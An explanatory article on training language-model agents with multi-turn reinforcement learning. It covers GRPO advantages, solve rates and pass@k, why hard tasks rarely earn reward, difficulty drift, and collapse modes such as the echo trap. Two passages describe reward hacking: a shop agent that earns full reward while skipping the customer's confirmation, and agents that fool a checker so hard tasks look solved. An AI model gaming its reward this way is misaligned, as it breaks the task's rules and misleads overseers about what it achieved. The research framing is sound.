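# Why reinforcement-learned agents keep solving the easy cases, and whether curricula or difficulty balancing help

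## How is an agent trained by reinforcement over many turns?

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in an environment, for example by calling software tools, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts a task, a checker scores the outcome, and a training program adjusts the model so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more probable. The agent is not shown correct answers. Developers use this method to train agents that browse the web, write software or serve customers. Often, the agent improves mainly on tasks it could already solve some of the time, while its attempts at many hard tasks earn no reward and those tasks stay unsolved. Most proposed remedies change which tasks the agent trains on, or how much each task counts.

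### One task, from instruction to reward

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In one, a shopper named Mei Davis, played by a second language model, wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order. If only one of the two is possible, Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to hear both amounts. The agent starts with the shop's rules and fifteen tools, seven of which can change the shop's database, and has to learn what Davis wants from the messages Davis types.

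In a good attempt, the agent might ask who is writing, look up the order and the prices of other pet beds and chairs, and work out that the return saves 54.04 and the exchange 41.64. It would then tell Davis both figures, wait for a yes, and call the return tool with the right order number, item and credit card. A turn is one action by the agent and the environment's response. An attempt is one complete run at the task, which papers also call a rollout or a trajectory.

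When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The reward is 1 if both tests pass and 0 otherwise. The check is objective and easy to run, but Yao and colleagues point out that it can still give a reward of 1 to an agent that breaks the shop's rules by issuing the return without asking for confirmation.

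This kind of reward is sparse. It comes only at the end of an attempt, and on hard tasks it is rarely above zero. In their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe this as the typical arrangement for language models, with zero at every intermediate step and one score at the end. An agent that finds the order, computes both savings and then calls the exchange tool by mistake gets 0, the same as an agent that never finds the order.

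### Solve rate and pass@k

The same agent can succeed at Davis's task on Monday and fail on Tuesday, because both the agent and the simulated customer sample their words at random. Each task therefore has a solve rate, p: the probability that the current model succeeds in one attempt. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. For a known solve rate it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. From n recorded attempts with c successes, the unbiased estimate is

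pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing k attempts out of n. With 2 successes in 8 attempts, pass@1 is 0.25 and pass@4 is about 0.79. A high pass@k beside a low pass@1 means that the model can solve the task but seldom does.

An average solve rate doesn't show how much the rate varies between tasks. In 2024 GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, solved about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt. Yao and colleagues also found that it solved a task in all of eight attempts about 25% of the time. If every task had a solve rate of 61%, that figure would have been about 2%. So the model must have solved many of the tasks nearly every time, and others much less often than 61%.

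### The policy gradient

Researchers call the model under training the policy, since it works as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability in view of everything read so far. Training seeks the policy with the highest expected reward. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, write the direction of improvement for an agent as

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | u, sₜ) ].

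θ is the model's adjustable numbers, J(θ) is the expected reward, τ is one attempt and R(τ) is its reward. π(aₜ | u, sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ, given the instruction u and the history sₜ up to that turn. The gradient ∇ log π is the change to θ that would make the action more probable. Training raises the probability of each action in an attempt in proportion to the reward of the whole attempt, averaged over many attempts.

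On its own, the formula gives noisy updates. With rewards of 0 and 1, it reinforces every success equally, whether routine or surprising, and failures contribute nothing to the update. The usual fix is to subtract a reference value, called a baseline, from the reward. The result, called the advantage, is positive for an attempt that did better than the baseline and negative for one that did worse. If the baseline does not depend on the action, subtracting it reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update, a standard result that Bay and Yearick (2026) restate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

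Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, gets its baseline from a second model, typically similar in size to the policy, that is trained to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses fewer computing resources because its baseline is the average reward of several attempts at the same task.

### GRPO step by step

1. The training program draws a batch of tasks and keeps a frozen copy of the current policy.
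2. The copy makes G separate attempts at each task. These G attempts are the group.
3. The checker gives each attempt i its reward Rᵢ.
4. The program computes the attempt's advantage, Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.
5. The program adjusts the policy so that the tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time) become more probable in attempts with a positive advantage and less probable in those with a negative one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability far in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model.

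The cycle then repeats with new attempts. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per mathematics question. Agents tend to get fewer attempts per task. Xi and colleagues used 8, and *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues), a system for training agents on small games, used 16 attempts at each of 8 tasks, for 200 rounds.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), a variant that subtracts the group mean from the reward but drops the division by the standard deviation. It also drops the division by answer length, because dividing by length weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer and so favours long wrong answers over short ones.

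Suppose an agent attempts Davis's task eight times and succeeds twice, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward, which gives each success 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failure 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. The values for other groups of eight are as follows.

| Successes out of 8 | Kind of group | Dr. GRPO: each success / each failure | GRPO: each success / each failure |
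|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all-fail | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | mixed | +0.875 / −0.125 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | mixed | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | mixed | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 7 | mixed | +0.125 / −0.875 | +0.38 / −2.65 |
| 8 | all-pass | 0 / none | 0 / none |

Dividing by the group's standard deviation matters most for lopsided groups. A lone success among eight attempts has an advantage of 0.875 without the division and 2.65 with it, roughly triple, while in an evenly split group the division only doubles the advantages. Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because it gives extra weight to tasks that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. This bias partly determines which tasks improve fastest.

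In the top and bottom rows, all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, so every reward equals the mean (0 or 1) and every advantage is zero, whatever the divisor. (GRPO would strictly be dividing zero by zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.) These attempts take as much computing as any others, but they contribute nothing to the update apart from the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

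Such groups can make up most of a training set. *MagicBeanStalk* (Lu, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) pooled about 78,000 mathematics problems and had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answer each one eight times. Only 12.2% of the problems gave mixed groups. The model failed every attempt on 6.3% and solved the other 81.5% every time, so the waste came mostly from problems that were too easy. The problems were single-turn and the model was strong, so a collection of agent tasks may well have the opposite balance.

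### One advantage for every turn

GRPO computes one number per attempt and assigns it to every token in that attempt. This is crude but workable for a short answer to a mathematics question. Wang and colleagues used the same rule for agents, where an attempt has many turns and the decisive mistake may occur in only one of them.

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who flatters the agent while asking it to cancel two reservations and change a third. Before training, the agent took 56 turns. It identified the customer's reservations correctly and understood the cancellation rules, but then called the cancellation tool with the wrong reservation number and received a reward of 0. In a mixed group, GRPO would lower the probability of everything in that attempt, including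 the correct look-ups. After training with a modified method, the agent finished the task in 28 turns and got both required actions right.

Plain GRPO cannot separate the look-ups from the wrong call within one attempt. *AgentOPSD* (2026), which proposes a turn-by-turn replacement, makes the same criticism. *RTPO* (2026) goes further and argues that the shared number is not a valid measure of any single turn, because it mixes the effect of that turn with the effects of the situation the agent was already in and of later chance events. The group mean is not a fair comparison either. By the fifth turn, two attempts at the same task may have reached quite different situations, so the better outcome of one is little evidence about the fifth action of the other.

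Much of this averages out over enough attempts. A harmless look-up occurs in successes and failures alike, so its upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. Modecrua and colleagues found that, across 5,952 attempts, the frequency of read-only tool calls differed by only 0.1 percentage points between passing and failing attempts, while the frequency of calls that exactly matched the reference solution differed by 67.1 points. The data can therefore tell these kinds of call apart, but only over many attempts, and a group contains perhaps eight.

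It is harder to establish how much this crudeness hurts performance. In the same study, plain GRPO lowered a 30-billion-parameter model's score on a separate set of airline tasks from 58.0% to 54.0%, while a variant that also computes advantages at each turn position raised it to 68.0%. But the first run lasted 480 steps and the second only 60, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of crediting turns separately.

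### Difficulty depends on the policy, and it moves

In GRPO, a task's difficulty depends on its solve rate p under the current policy, not on how hard it looks to a person, so difficulty is usually defined as 1 − p. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (Li, Chen and Lu, 2026) uses this definition. A task is easy if its solve rate is high, and hard if it is low, for a stated model at a stated time.

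A task's difficulty label depends on the model. When Lu and colleagues switched models on a fixed set of mathematics problems, 32.3% of the problems moved between the all-fail, mixed and all-pass categories. The same is true of agent tasks. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) ran three models on τ²-bench, the successor to the benchmark in the Davis example, and kept for each model only the tasks on which it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. From the same set of test tasks, this left 28 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 38 for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and 41 for GPT-5-mini.

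Limits on the length of an attempt can also make a problem look harder than it is. When Lu and colleagues raised the maximum length of an answer from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of problems that gpt-oss-120b never solved fell from 33.1% to 10.6%. Many of the apparent failures were answers cut off before the end. A cap on the number of turns presumably cuts off some of an agent's attempts in the same way.

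Training changes how difficult tasks are for an agent. Xi and colleagues sorted tasks in five agent environments into easy and hard by the average success of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, over eight attempts. In TextCraft, a game of crafting items from recipes, the model initially scored 46.9% on the easy test tasks and 16.0% on the hard ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 52.3% on the hard tasks, higher than its initial score on the easy ones.

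Li and colleagues tracked individual problems during training, though in single-turn school mathematics, by sampling 32 answers to each of 1,495 problems at intervals. Of the 270 problems that began with a solve rate between 0.375 and 0.625, only 56 were in that band at the end, and 104 others had moved into it. The ranking of problems from easy to hard still stayed fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between start and finish. The solve rate reversed direction at least once for about 53% of problems when counting only changes of 0.125 or more, but for only 5% when the threshold was 0.25. Some of the reversals at the lower threshold may be sampling noise, because for a problem with a solve rate near 0.5, a change of 0.125 between two estimates from 32 samples is only one standard error.

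Sampling noise is worse with the groups of eight attempts that training usually provides. If a task's true solve rate is one half, about 93% of such groups will contain two to six successes, giving estimates from 0.25 to 0.75. A task that fails all eight attempts may still have a solve rate above zero. More attempts sharpen the estimate, but each one may take an agent dozens of turns. Reusing old estimates avoids the extra attempts, but those estimates can be out of date. *DARE* (2026) compared several existing estimators during the training of a small mathematics model, measuring their error against the current policy's failure rate over a fresh group. Every estimator's error began to grow after roughly 40 training steps.

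## What does it look like when an agent keeps solving the easy cases?

The complaint that an agent "keeps solving the easy cases" can mean three things. The training program may be using attempts on tasks the agent has already mastered. The agent may be improving mainly on easier tasks while the hard ones stay unsolved. Or the agent may have found one routine that earns rewards and now applies it everywhere. Any of these can happen without the others, so each needs its own evidence. The first requires a count of where the attempts go, the second requires solve rates broken down by difficulty, and the third requires a record of what the agent does.

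### Attempts spent on mastered tasks

In *STEP*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on 128 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, and gave every task the same number of attempts. On average, about 60% of the successful attempts came from tasks that the agent was already solving more than 80% of the time. The share was about this high even early in training, when the agent solved few tasks that reliably.

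Chen and colleagues conclude that equal sampling wastes a significant part of the budget. They may well be right, but the 60% figure overstates the waste because it is a share of successes, not attempts. If an agent always solves one of ten tasks and solves each of the other nine 5% of the time, equal sampling spends only 10% of attempts on the mastered task, yet that task supplies 69% of the successes.

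The waste grows as training succeeds. Bay and Yearick simulated GRPO on 6,000 artificial tasks, each modeled as a coin flip whose chance of success could change with training. The starting solve rates came from a real mathematics dataset. The share of groups with no signal rose towards one because more tasks became all-pass. These groups mainly waste time, and for agents that can be a lot of time. In the *STEP* experiments, a batch of 256 attempts took 3,856 turns, and most of the time on each turn was spent on the environment rather than the model.

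### Improvement that leaves the hard tasks behind

*When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest figures on uneven improvement. The paper proposes a method called SPLICE for learning from all-fail groups, but it also reports results for plain GRPO by difficulty. The agent, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B, trained on 3,200 software tasks, such as fixing a reported bug so that a set of tests passes. The solve rates in the table below come from the paper. Multiplying each rate by the number of tasks gives the expected successes if the agent tried every task once.

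| Class | Tasks | Solve rate before | Solve rate after | Expected successes before | Expected successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 342 | 99.4% | 99.3% | 340 | 340 |
| Medium | 1,087 | 0.5% | 10.9% | 5 | 118 |
| Hard | 1,771 | 0.2% | 6.4% | 4 | 113 |
| All | 3,200 | 10.9% | 17.9% | 349 | 571 |

The average rises by seven points, but the easy tasks, which make up 11% of the pool, still account for about 59% of the successes after training. The trained agent solved only 8.1% of the 2,858 tasks in the other two classes when it tried each one once.

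The agent had no room to improve on the easy tasks, so the whole gain came from tasks it had failed at the start. But after training, about 89% of attempts at medium tasks and 94% of attempts at hard ones still earned no reward.

Before training, Hou and colleagues ran the agent and a larger coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, once on each task. They called a task easy if the agent solved it, medium if only the larger model did, and hard if both failed. The agent could solve almost none of the medium or hard tasks, so "medium" does not mean that it solved a task about half the time. The larger model's success seems to mark tasks that the agent could learn more easily.

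Although each label came from a single attempt, the labels were mostly reliable, since the untrained agent solved 99.4% of the easy tasks again in fresh attempts. This implies that nearly every task had a solve rate close to 0 or 1, which left few partly solved tasks for GRPO to learn from. The 8.1% figure also comes from one attempt per task, so it is the average solve rate on those tasks. The share that the agent could solve at least once in several attempts may be higher.

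Plain GRPO did much better in another setting. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, used it as the baseline for their own method, TriGRPO, on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They first ran the untrained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 64 times on each of 128 tasks that they kept out of training. After 150 training steps, the agent's solve rate was

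- 94.1% on the 38 tasks with an initial solve rate above 20%,
- 69.0% on the 50 tasks with a lower initial rate that was still above zero, and
- 38.1% on the 40 tasks that the untrained model had never solved.

The order is the same as in the software experiment, but going from no successes in 64 trials to 38% is hardly being stuck. (No success in 64 trials is compatible with a true solve rate of up to about 4.6%, so some of these tasks were probably not quite out of reach.)

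The 38.1% is an average over tasks that the agent solved at very different rates. After training, the agent tried each of the 40 tasks four times. It solved 27 at least once, but only 7 of those every time, and it never solved the other 13. If its chance of success had been 38.1% on every task, it would have solved about 34 at least once and fewer than one all four times. So the agent had learned to solve a few of these tasks reliably, others only some of the time, and some perhaps not at all.

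It is unclear why the two experiments differ so much. ALFWorld has only six types of chore, so practice on one chore probably helps with many others. Software repairs have less in common, and an attempt at one could take up to 150 turns in Hou and colleagues' set-up. Both papers also use plain GRPO as the baseline to beat, and researchers have little reason to make a baseline perform as well as it can.

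The result also depends on what counts as difficult. In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on versions of TextWorld, a text adventure game. Training raised success from 17% to 88% with two rooms and three objects, and from 3% to 51% with eight rooms and twelve objects. The gain in the larger version was smaller in percentage points (48 versus 71) but larger as a ratio (about seventeenfold versus fivefold). These were separate training runs, so easy tasks were not crowding out hard ones.

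The same study found no such decline on software tasks when it measured difficulty by the length of the reference solution. The trained agent's score rose by 2.4 points on tasks with short solutions, 6.1 on medium ones and 7.8 on long ones. When the study sorted tasks by number of tests instead, the gains were 9.3, 4.7 and 8.8 points, with no clear trend. The software experiments used only 25 evaluation tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. Agents often, but not always, leave behind tasks with low solve rates. Tasks with long solutions don't necessarily have low solve rates, so these results don't test that tendency directly.

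### One routine for every task

An agent can also narrow its behaviour while its average score goes up. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about the spatial layout of images and can call a tool to locate objects in them. Early in GRPO training, it used the tool about 20% of the time. By step 80, tool use had fallen to near 2%, while accuracy had risen steadily to 59.2%. The same thing happened with a training set five times as large.

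That could be sensible if the tool seldom helped enough to justify using it. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), narrowing looks more harmful. A small model learned to coordinate several tools. Without a reward for variety, the number of different tools it used per attempt dropped quickly and stayed low, and its accuracy levelled off early, below what it reached with the reward.

Repeating the same solution to a task hurts an agent mostly when conditions change. Fu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents*, compared two agents in ALFWorld, one with ordinary training and one with an added incentive to visit different places on the way to a solution. Both put a spray bottle in a cabinet in all eight attempts, but the second agent took more varied routes. Across all tasks, the second agent succeeded slightly less often,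 90.5% against 91.6%. But on a subset of tasks with known alternative solutions, training for variety raised success by 7.5 percentage points when the researchers disrupted the environment, and by 8.3 points when the user put some locations off limits.

None of this establishes that a fixed routine is why hard tasks stay unsolved. An agent with one good routine could solve the hard tasks that suit it, and an agent that varies its behaviour could still fail them all. Solve rates by difficulty can't confirm this explanation or rule it out, so the attempts themselves need to be examined.

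### Reward hacking, falling pass@k and the echo trap

Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the task was meant to require. The shopping agent that issues a return without asking the customer for confirmation is a mild example. When an agent keeps solving the easy cases, its successes are genuine, but too few of them are on hard tasks. If the agent finds a way to fool the checker on hard tasks, its solve rate on them will rise and the problem will seem to be fixed. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) warn in *EvoTrainer* that good scores can hide this kind of reward hacking. Their system, in which one AI model manages the training of another, rejected some high-scoring versions of the agent as invalid after examining more than the score.

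If pass@k falls at large k, the trained model solves fewer distinct tasks than the untrained model did when given many attempts at each. This differs from staying stuck on hard tasks, because the model has lost some tasks it could previously solve. The concern comes mainly from research on single-turn tasks. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO often raised the probability of correct solutions that were already probable, but almost never did so for the rarest correct ones, which matter most for pass@k at large k.

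Agents seem to fare better on this measure. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that trained agents stayed ahead of their untrained versions on four interactive benchmarks as the number of attempts grew. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a trained and an untrained model 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two searches, with the second depending on what the first found. The trained model solved five questions that the untrained model never did, and failed one that the untrained model solved. The counts were the same on 100 questions with two independent searches.

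These counts are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as lopsided as five to one would occur about 22% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as the combined ten to two about 4% of the time. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training and for which the agent had no search tool, the model gained three and lost three, which gives a rough idea of the noise. The evidence favours a modest expansion in what the agent can do at all. This is compatible with slow progress on hard tasks, because gaining four questions in a hundred leaves most of the unsolved ones unsolved.

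The echo trap, a term Wang and colleagues introduced in *RAGEN*, is a more dramatic breakdown in which the agent repeats the same reasoning until its performance collapses. In one of their games, the agent chose between two slot machines named Dragon and Phoenix. At first it offered varied guesses about what the names might imply for the payouts. By step 150 it was writing nearly identical sentences saying it would pick Dragon, without giving a reason. Most runs improved before they deteriorated, and with GRPO in a box-pushing puzzle the decline began as early as step 10. An agent that keeps solving the easy cases does not deteriorate like this, because its solve rate on them stays high.

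The survey *Deep Research* (2025) connects the echo trap with reward hacking. It argues that a reward based only on the outcome cannot distinguish a lucky success from a well-reasoned one, so training may reinforce skipped steps and invented reasoning. This is a plausible account of how the trap starts, but an agent can also fall into it without reward hacking.

Wang and colleagues proposed using the spread of rewards within a group as an early warning of collapse. In one run on a game of crossing a frozen lake, the spread dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward did not collapse until step 90. But the spread also shrinks when the agent masters a task, so a researcher can't tell from a drop alone whether the agent is heading for collapse or mastering the task.

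Later work by an overlapping team changed the picture of the collapse. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, found that an agent's reasoning can remain varied and still have little to do with the task in front of it. They call this template collapse. Researchers usually monitor variety with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's text is, and the total splits into two parts:

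H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X).

X is the input and Z is the agent's reasoning. H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies between attempts at the same input, and the mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much it depends on the input. In template collapse, H(Z | X) stays high while I(X; Z) falls. To estimate the dependence, the researchers computed the model's probability of producing a piece of reasoning given each input in the batch, then checked whether that probability was highest for the true input. With 64 inputs, reasoning that didn't depend on the input would pass this test 1.6% of the time by chance.

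In these experiments, the dependence on the input fell well before the success rate did. Across runs, the best version of the measure correlated modestly with success (0.39), while the correlations for entropy had the wrong sign and were slightly negative, between −0.11 and −0.14.

The proposed explanation links the collapse to task difficulty. The part of the update that comes from rewards is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards within the group. For a reward of 0 or 1, that standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is close to zero for both mastered and hopeless tasks. Other parts of the update, such as the penalty for drifting from the reference model, do not shrink in the same way, and they affect the reasoning regardless of the input. To test this explanation, Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted tasks into quarters by reward spread and trained a separate agent on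 each quarter. Success and dependence on the input both declined steadily from the quarter with the most spread to the quarter with the least. Training mostly on very easy and very hard tasks may therefore make the agent less attentive to the task, as well as wasting attempts.

### How to detect the pattern

The average success rate can rise even if the hard tasks don't improve, so the basic check is to sort a fixed set of tasks by initial solve rate and track each group separately. Tasks should stay in their original groups, because if researchers re-sorted them at every checkpoint, hard tasks that improved would leave the hard group, and that group would never appear to improve. Tasks also move back and forth between difficulty bands. Among the school mathematics problems that Li and colleagues tracked, 81–84% of those that left their initial band later returned to it.

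Difficulty labels and starting solve rates should come from separate sets of attempts. A task with a solve rate of 30% fails four attempts in a row 24% of the time. If those four failures are used both to label the task hard and to set its starting solve rate at zero, it will seem to improve by 30 points without any training. Hou and colleagues avoided this by using independent attempts for each. Zhao and colleagues used the same trials for both, but with 64 trials per task the distortion is small. Their approach required 8,192 attempts before training began.

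The shares of all-pass, mixed and all-fail groups can be computed without extra rollouts, since GRPO produces the groups anyway. If the all-pass share grows and the mixed share shrinks while the all-fail share barely changes, the agent is mastering tasks it could already partly solve and not reaching new ones. Seeing this pattern requires counting all-pass and all-fail groups separately. The *EvoTrainer* system combines them by tracking the share of "dead" groups, those with no reward spread. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, that combined share approached one even though GRPO had brought the initially hardest quarter of the tasks to an average solve rate of 99%. It could also approach one if every hard task stayed at a solve rate of zero. The shares also shift whenever the training program changes which tasks it samples, so they are easiest to interpret when the task mix is constant.

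Repeated trials after training can separate the tasks the agent never solves from those it sometimes solves, as they did for the 40 ALFWorld tasks. Four trials per task are enough for a rough sorting, though even an agent that solves a task 90% of the time will succeed in all four trials only 66% of the time.

Tests before and after training have to use the same generous limit on turns. Zhu and colleagues found that the advantage of trained agents shrank under tight limits and reversed on some tasks, apparently because much of what the agents had learned was how to recover from mistakes. In Wang and Ammanabrolu's software experiments, a trained agent limited to 10 tool calls scored 3%, the same as the untrained model. With a limit of 40 calls and a longer text limit, the trained agent scored 22% and the untrained one 4%.

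## Why do hard tasks so rarely give any reward?

When rewards are sparse, an agent earns one only if its whole attempt succeeds. Even an agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can therefore fail a long task nearly every time.

### If every turn has to succeed

Suppose a task takes T turns, the agent gets each turn right with probability q, the turns are independent, and one wrong turn ruins the attempt. The solve rate is then

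p = qᵀ.

GRPO learns from rewards only when a group is mixed. For eight attempts, the probability of that is

P(mixed) = 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

For an agent that gets 95% of its turns right, the two formulas give the following.

| Turns | Solve rate | All-pass groups | Mixed groups | All-fail groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 66% | 34% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 77% | 13% | 87% | under 0.1% |
| 20 | 36% | under 0.1% | 97% | 3% |
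| 50 | 7.7% | under 0.1% | 47% | 53% |
| 100 | 0.6% | under 0.1% | 5% | 95% |

At 100 turns, the agent needs an average of about 169 attempts to succeed once. Very short tasks also give little signal, because the agent usually solves them all eight times. The best length for this agent is about 14 turns, where the solve rate is close to one half and 99% of groups contain both successes and failures.

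*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same model to calculate the task length at which the solve rate falls to s. With per-turn accuracy q, that length is ln s / ln q turns. For a solve rate of one half, it is 13.5 turns at 95% accuracy and 69 turns at 99%. An agent with 99% accuracy would solve the 100-turn task 37% of the time, and 97% of its groups would be mixed. A small gain in accuracy can therefore let an agent solve a task it almost always failed before, but the agent gets almost no reward from that task to learn from until its accuracy improves.

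### Where the model goes wrong

Sinha and colleagues point out that the formula assumes constant accuracy and no recovery from mistakes. Neither assumption holds. One makes the formula's estimate too high, and the other makes it too low.

Accuracy tends to fall as a task goes on. In one experiment, a model received a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and at each turn it had to look up one word and add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later on. Planted errors did not have this effect on models that reason at length before answering, so it may be small in recent agents.

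A step can also be harder because it belongs to a longer task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple multiplications and additions to complete in a single turn. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain went on to 48 steps. Under the simple model, the two counts should be about equal. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. An agent's prompt grows with every turn, so agents may well have the same problem, though Zhao did not test them.

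An agent that can recover from mistakes solves more tasks. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, examined the successful attempts of an agent that had learned to use a computer terminal by imitating a stronger model. In 82 of 111 successes, the agent had diagnosed and fixed something that went wrong. If the agent in the table could repair half its mistakes without using extra turns, its effective accuracy per turn would be 97.5%, and its solve rate at 50 turns would be 28% instead of 7.7%.

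The formula also treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord argued that a constant failure rate per minute of human working time fits data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish this, because a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

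Suppose that in one such mixture the agent's accuracy per turn is 99% on half the tasks and 90% on the other half. At 5 turns its average solve rate is 77%, the same as in the table. At 50 turns the average is 31%, four times the figure in the table, but the agent solves 61% of the easier half and only 0.5% of the harder half. About 98% of groups on the easier half then contain both successes and failures, compared with 4% on the harder half, so nearly all the learning signal comes from the easier half. Real tasks seem to vary like this. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which an agent's repeated runs at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, against about 60% if the runs had been independent.

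The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats independent errors as a useful starting assumption, not a law. It describes a simulated vending-machine business in which most runs by capable models made a profit, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. The formula still shows that all-fail groups can occur even when the agent isn't bad at individual turns.

### What training improves

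If p were equal to qᵀ, training could raise a task's solve rate only by improving the average turn. Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested whether training does improve it, in the study cited earlier for its results on pass@k and turn limits. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on four kinds of task: writing programs with feedback from tests (DeepCoder-MT), calling software tools (BFCL), querying databases (InterCode-SQL) and crossing a grid with holes in it (FrozenLake).

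Zhai and colleagues' main measure is Pass@(K,T), which is pass@k for K attempts of at most T turns each. They introduced it because extra attempts can't always make up for having too few turns. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent with a search tool must first find out who the director is. If it doesn't already know the name and can search only once per attempt, a thousand attempts are little better than one.

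To compare single turns, Zhu and colleagues took situations from the middle of attempts, half by the untrained model and half by the trained one, and sampled 16 next actions from both models in each. They scored grid moves by their exact value, which they could compute, and programming actions by the share of tests the new code passed. The trained 4-billion-parameter model acted better than the untrained one in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the grid situations. On average, its actions were no better than the untrained model's, and if anything slightly worse.

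The result reversed after mistakes. When the researchers put a bad action into the previous turn, the trained model acted better than the untrained one in 67.3% of programming situations and 65.7% of grid situations. It also finished the task more often, 38.5% against 22.9% of the time in programming and 51.3% against 38.6% on the grid. These mistakes were artificial, either a random step away from the goal or code that a smaller model had damaged. But in the tool-calling tasks, which contained 191 real errors, the trained model corrected 41.4% on its next action, against 27.2% for the untrained one.

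In these experiments, training raised the solve rate mostly through recovery, which the simple formula leaves out. Recovery uses up turns, which would explain why the trained agents lost their advantage when turns were scarce. The figures below give the percentage of tasks the smaller model solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turn limit and with the full limit. The last column is for BudgetMix RL, a modified training method.

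| Tasks | Turn limit | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 25% | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 |
| Grid | 100% | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Programming | 25% | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 |
| Programming | 100% | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Tool calls | 25% | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| Tool calls | 100% | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Databases | 25% | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 |
| Databases | 100% | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

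Some grid and tool-calling tasks are impossible to complete in so few turns. This limit can't explain the programming result, though, because a correct program can in principle be written in one turn.

BudgetMix RL varies the turn limit during training. For each group, the training program picks a random limit between 10% and 100% of the full number of turns, in steps of 10%. It tells the agent the limit and gives no reward if the agent runs out of turns. A short limit leaves the agent fewer turns to fix mistakes, so it has to get more right the first time. Across two model sizes and three training algorithms, BudgetMix beat ordinary training by an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the full turn limit, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters. At the full limit, the average gain was about 1.3 points, and in a few cases the score fell slightly.

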